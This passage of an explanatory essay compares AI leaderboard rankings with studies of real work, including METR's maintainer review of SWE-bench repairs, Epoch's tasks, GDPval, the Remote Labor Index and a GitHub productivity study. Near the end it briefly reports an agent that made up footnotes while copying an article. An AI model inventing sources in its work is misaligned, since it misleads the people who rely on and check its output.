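A 17-point lead would then be barely distinguishable from a tie, and indistinguishable if the scores varied more than that.

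The result that no model met the standard on any task is also easy to overstate. A model that fails all of 11 randomly chosen tasks could still be able to do up to about 24% of the work they represent, at 95% confidence. And Epoch's tasks weren't a random sample. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but the test then leaves out some of the work that models can already do.

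Another employer might also rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and wrote the tasks with 14 specialized companies. They also found Astra weak at software engineering and Fable 5.2 capable but expensive. This is consistent with Epoch's result, since a model can be better at Epoch's mix of research, design and coding and worse at one that includes chip design and law.

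A combined index hides differences between models on particular kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on the version that covers only software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Epoch's study is good evidence that models near the top of the benchmarks still can't do much of one research group's work without help. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is generally the better worker. Its most useful lesson for a buyer is probably that two models with the same index score can differ a lot on a particular employer's tasks, and that a trial with a dozen of those tasks can reveal large differences.

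### What project maintainers would accept

Another way to compare benchmarks with real work is to keep the benchmark's tasks but change who judges the results. In open-source software projects, programmers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.) The repairs came from five models and covered 95 tasks. About 265 of the repairs had passed SWE-bench's tests.

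Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, without saying who had written any of the code. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's repairs for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 repairs. The true acceptance rate for human repairs could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points, still large even at the low end.

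Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the fault, and others broke something else. Stronger tests can catch both kinds of error. But maintainers also rejected working code because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and SWE-bench's tests don't check for either.

The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the code. This made the comparison harder on the agents than real work would be. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The comparison was lenient about tests, because METR told the maintainers to ignore their absence when they would normally expect a repair to include them.

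The study also shows how a change of judge can affect the order. METR gives the average gap both for all five models and for the four Claude models alone, so it is possible to work out the gap for the fifth, GPT-5:

| | Passed the tests | Acceptable to maintainers, adjusted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | about 26% | about 39 points |
| Average of four Claude models | 54% | about 33% | about 21 points |

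GPT-5 was 10 points above the Claude average on the tests but appears to have been several points below it in the share of repairs that maintainers accepted. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. The estimate for GPT-5 is based on fewer than 20 accepted repairs, so the reversal could be due to chance. All five models also used the same scaffold, which may have suited some better than others. Still, a buyer who saw only the number of tasks on which each model passed the tests would have thought GPT-5 (61), Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63) almost interchangeable.

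### Comparisons with human professionals

OpenAI built GDPval, the dataset behind the GDPval-AA leaderboard, to compare models with people. In the original test, professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. GDPval-AA rates entrants only against one another, so its ratings don't show whether an entrant is better than a person.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts on GDPval by early 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better still. Ho nevertheless considers GDPval a poor early indicator of automation, because AI's effect on the economy was still muted. His explanation is that benchmarks need clearly defined tasks so that people can run them quickly and often, while real jobs are full of work that is hard to specify.

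This explanation is plausible, but muted economic effects are weak evidence for it. Companies need time to adopt a new model and reorganize their work around it, so a test could correctly measure the quality of a model's work long before the effects appeared. GDPval and Epoch's tests also set different standards. A model reaches parity on GDPval if the judges prefer its work about as often as an expert's, whereas Epoch asks whether the work is good enough to use without correction. Even experts' finished work may not meet a standard like Epoch's, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs that the projects had once merged.

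GDPval's public tasks may also have become less useful for ranking the best models. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data and tests, has written an extended set of tasks and lists five models' scores on both sets:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks (rank) | Mercor's extended set (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% (1) | 61.8% (3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% (2) | 62.9% (2) |
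| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% (3) | 57.8% (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% (4) | 58.9% (4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% (5) | 65.3% (1) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, which is weak evidence against the public tasks. There are only five models, and the result depends almost entirely on Fable 5, which moved from last to first. The other four are within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks. They may have gained from training on similar material, or Fable 5 may have had trouble with something specific to the public tasks. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate.

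The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test, made up of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project only if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as that of the professional who did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark was released. Success rates have since reached 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

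Part of that rise comes from better scaffolds. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the newer agents could operate over 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent also criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The three newer models' scores are easier to compare with one another than with the original 2.5%.

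### OpenAI's internal research tasks

AI companies can observe their own staff using agents, which gives them far more examples than an outside study could collect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

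With a spread this wide, a rank based on the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Against a rival that succeeded at 60% of the monitoring tasks and 50% of the coding tasks, OpenAI's agent would lead only if monitoring made up more than about 57% of the work. The average would not help a team that needed only one of the two kinds of work.

Most leaderboards also count only unaided successes, so they underestimate an agent that needs one short correction to finish a day's work. Their ranks don't show which agents are easiest to correct, either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose in OpenAI's earlier results, from January to July, but someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

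OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and they probably try harder ones as the agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the progress. But staff may also learn to avoid tasks that agents are bad at, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI was also measuring only its own agents, so readers can't use the figures to check a leaderboard's order.

### From completed tasks to finished products

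An agent can complete more tasks without its users producing much more that anyone wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of their work and their use of AI tools. They compared changes in the output of developers who adopted a tool with changes in the output of similar developers who hadn't. The number of saved changes to code rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The total rise reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

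The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows what such a low value implies. If *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort, each equals 1 at the start, and both have equal weight, then

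output = (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI effort rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

Developers who adopt a tool may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't correct for. For example, they may adopt it just as they begin a busy project. The study also doesn't compare individual agents, so it doesn't show that leaderboards rank them wrongly, though the more autonomous tools did have larger effects on coding. It does show that a higher success rate on coding tasks may have little effect on what a company releases if code review is the bottleneck.

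In that case, a lower-ranked agent can be the more useful one. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time, but its work takes 30 minutes to check. Agent B succeeds 70% of the time and writes clearer code that takes 10 minutes to check. If the programmer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time per task is

- with agent A, 30 + 0.20 × 60 = 42 minutes;
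- with agent B, 10 + 0.30 × 60 = 28 minutes.

A would rank higher on a leaderboard, but B saves almost twice as much time. The maintainers complained about verbose and unconventional code, which suggests that checking the code often takes substantial time.

Checking an agent's work may also become harder as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks on which Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, which a user would notice quickly. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A user might have to repeat much of the work to find such a mistake.

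### Verifiable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the work on HAL, argues in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if a program or an answer key can settle whether the result is right.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Ho points out that the quality of an article is hard to measure, which makes it hard for AI companies to train models to write better ones. Training models to pass a hidden test is much easier. Because success is easy to measure on verifiable tasks, leaderboards mostly use them and companies train on them. Leaderboards may therefore be most informative about the skills that are improving fastest.

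The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Epoch's models did better at clearly defined tasks, and METR's maintainers rejected many repairs that had passed the tests. METR also found that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Without GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the data are compatible with a gap that is growing, steady or shrinking. On the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is open-ended, the best success rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, though from a very low starting point.

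### The case for benchmarks

METR says that benchmarks carry useful information and that forecasters should treat them as one piece of evidence among several. It doesn't conclude that people should stop using them to compare models. Studies of real work also have serious weaknesses, most of them hard to avoid.

Comparisons with real work are slow. METR published its review in March 2026, but the newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn. A leaderboard can test a new model within days. The comparisons are also small, because skilled people have to read every result. METR's four maintainers covered 3 of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects, and Ho's first attempt to automate work at Epoch had three tasks.

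Repeating such studies is difficult too. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. When it tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers had probably benefited most from it, so METR (2026) believes the new data underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers are probably gaining more from AI than they were a year earlier, but it can't tell how much from the new experiment.

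Human judgment also varies between studies. One employer's graders may care about clear charts and another's about legal detail, and neither employer can keep exactly the same standard when its graders change. A fixed set of tests scores every entrant by the same rule, even if the rule is imperfect.

Newer models that score higher on benchmarks have generally also done better at real work. In February 2026, Ho tried the best available agents on three work tasks. One built a working website for an economic model, but many of its figures were wrong. Another wrote an article that still had so many errors after about 40 comments that Ho would rather have started again. A third copied an article into a publishing tool and made up the footnotes. By October, the leading models met about two thirds of the criteria on Epoch's larger set of tasks, and Epoch had begun to give them some of its charting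 work. The two tests used different tasks, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from them, but they show improvement, as the benchmarks do. OpenAI's internal success rates and the results on the Remote Labor Index have also risen.

This agreement supports using benchmarks to tell a much stronger generation of models from a weaker one. It is weak support for choosing between current leaders by rank. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra belong to the same generation and roughly tie on Epoch's index, but they finish in opposite orders on Epoch's work and on GDPx. A company could use a leaderboard to narrow the field to three or four agents, then have its own staff grade the agents' work on a sample of the company's tasks and record how long checking and corrections take.
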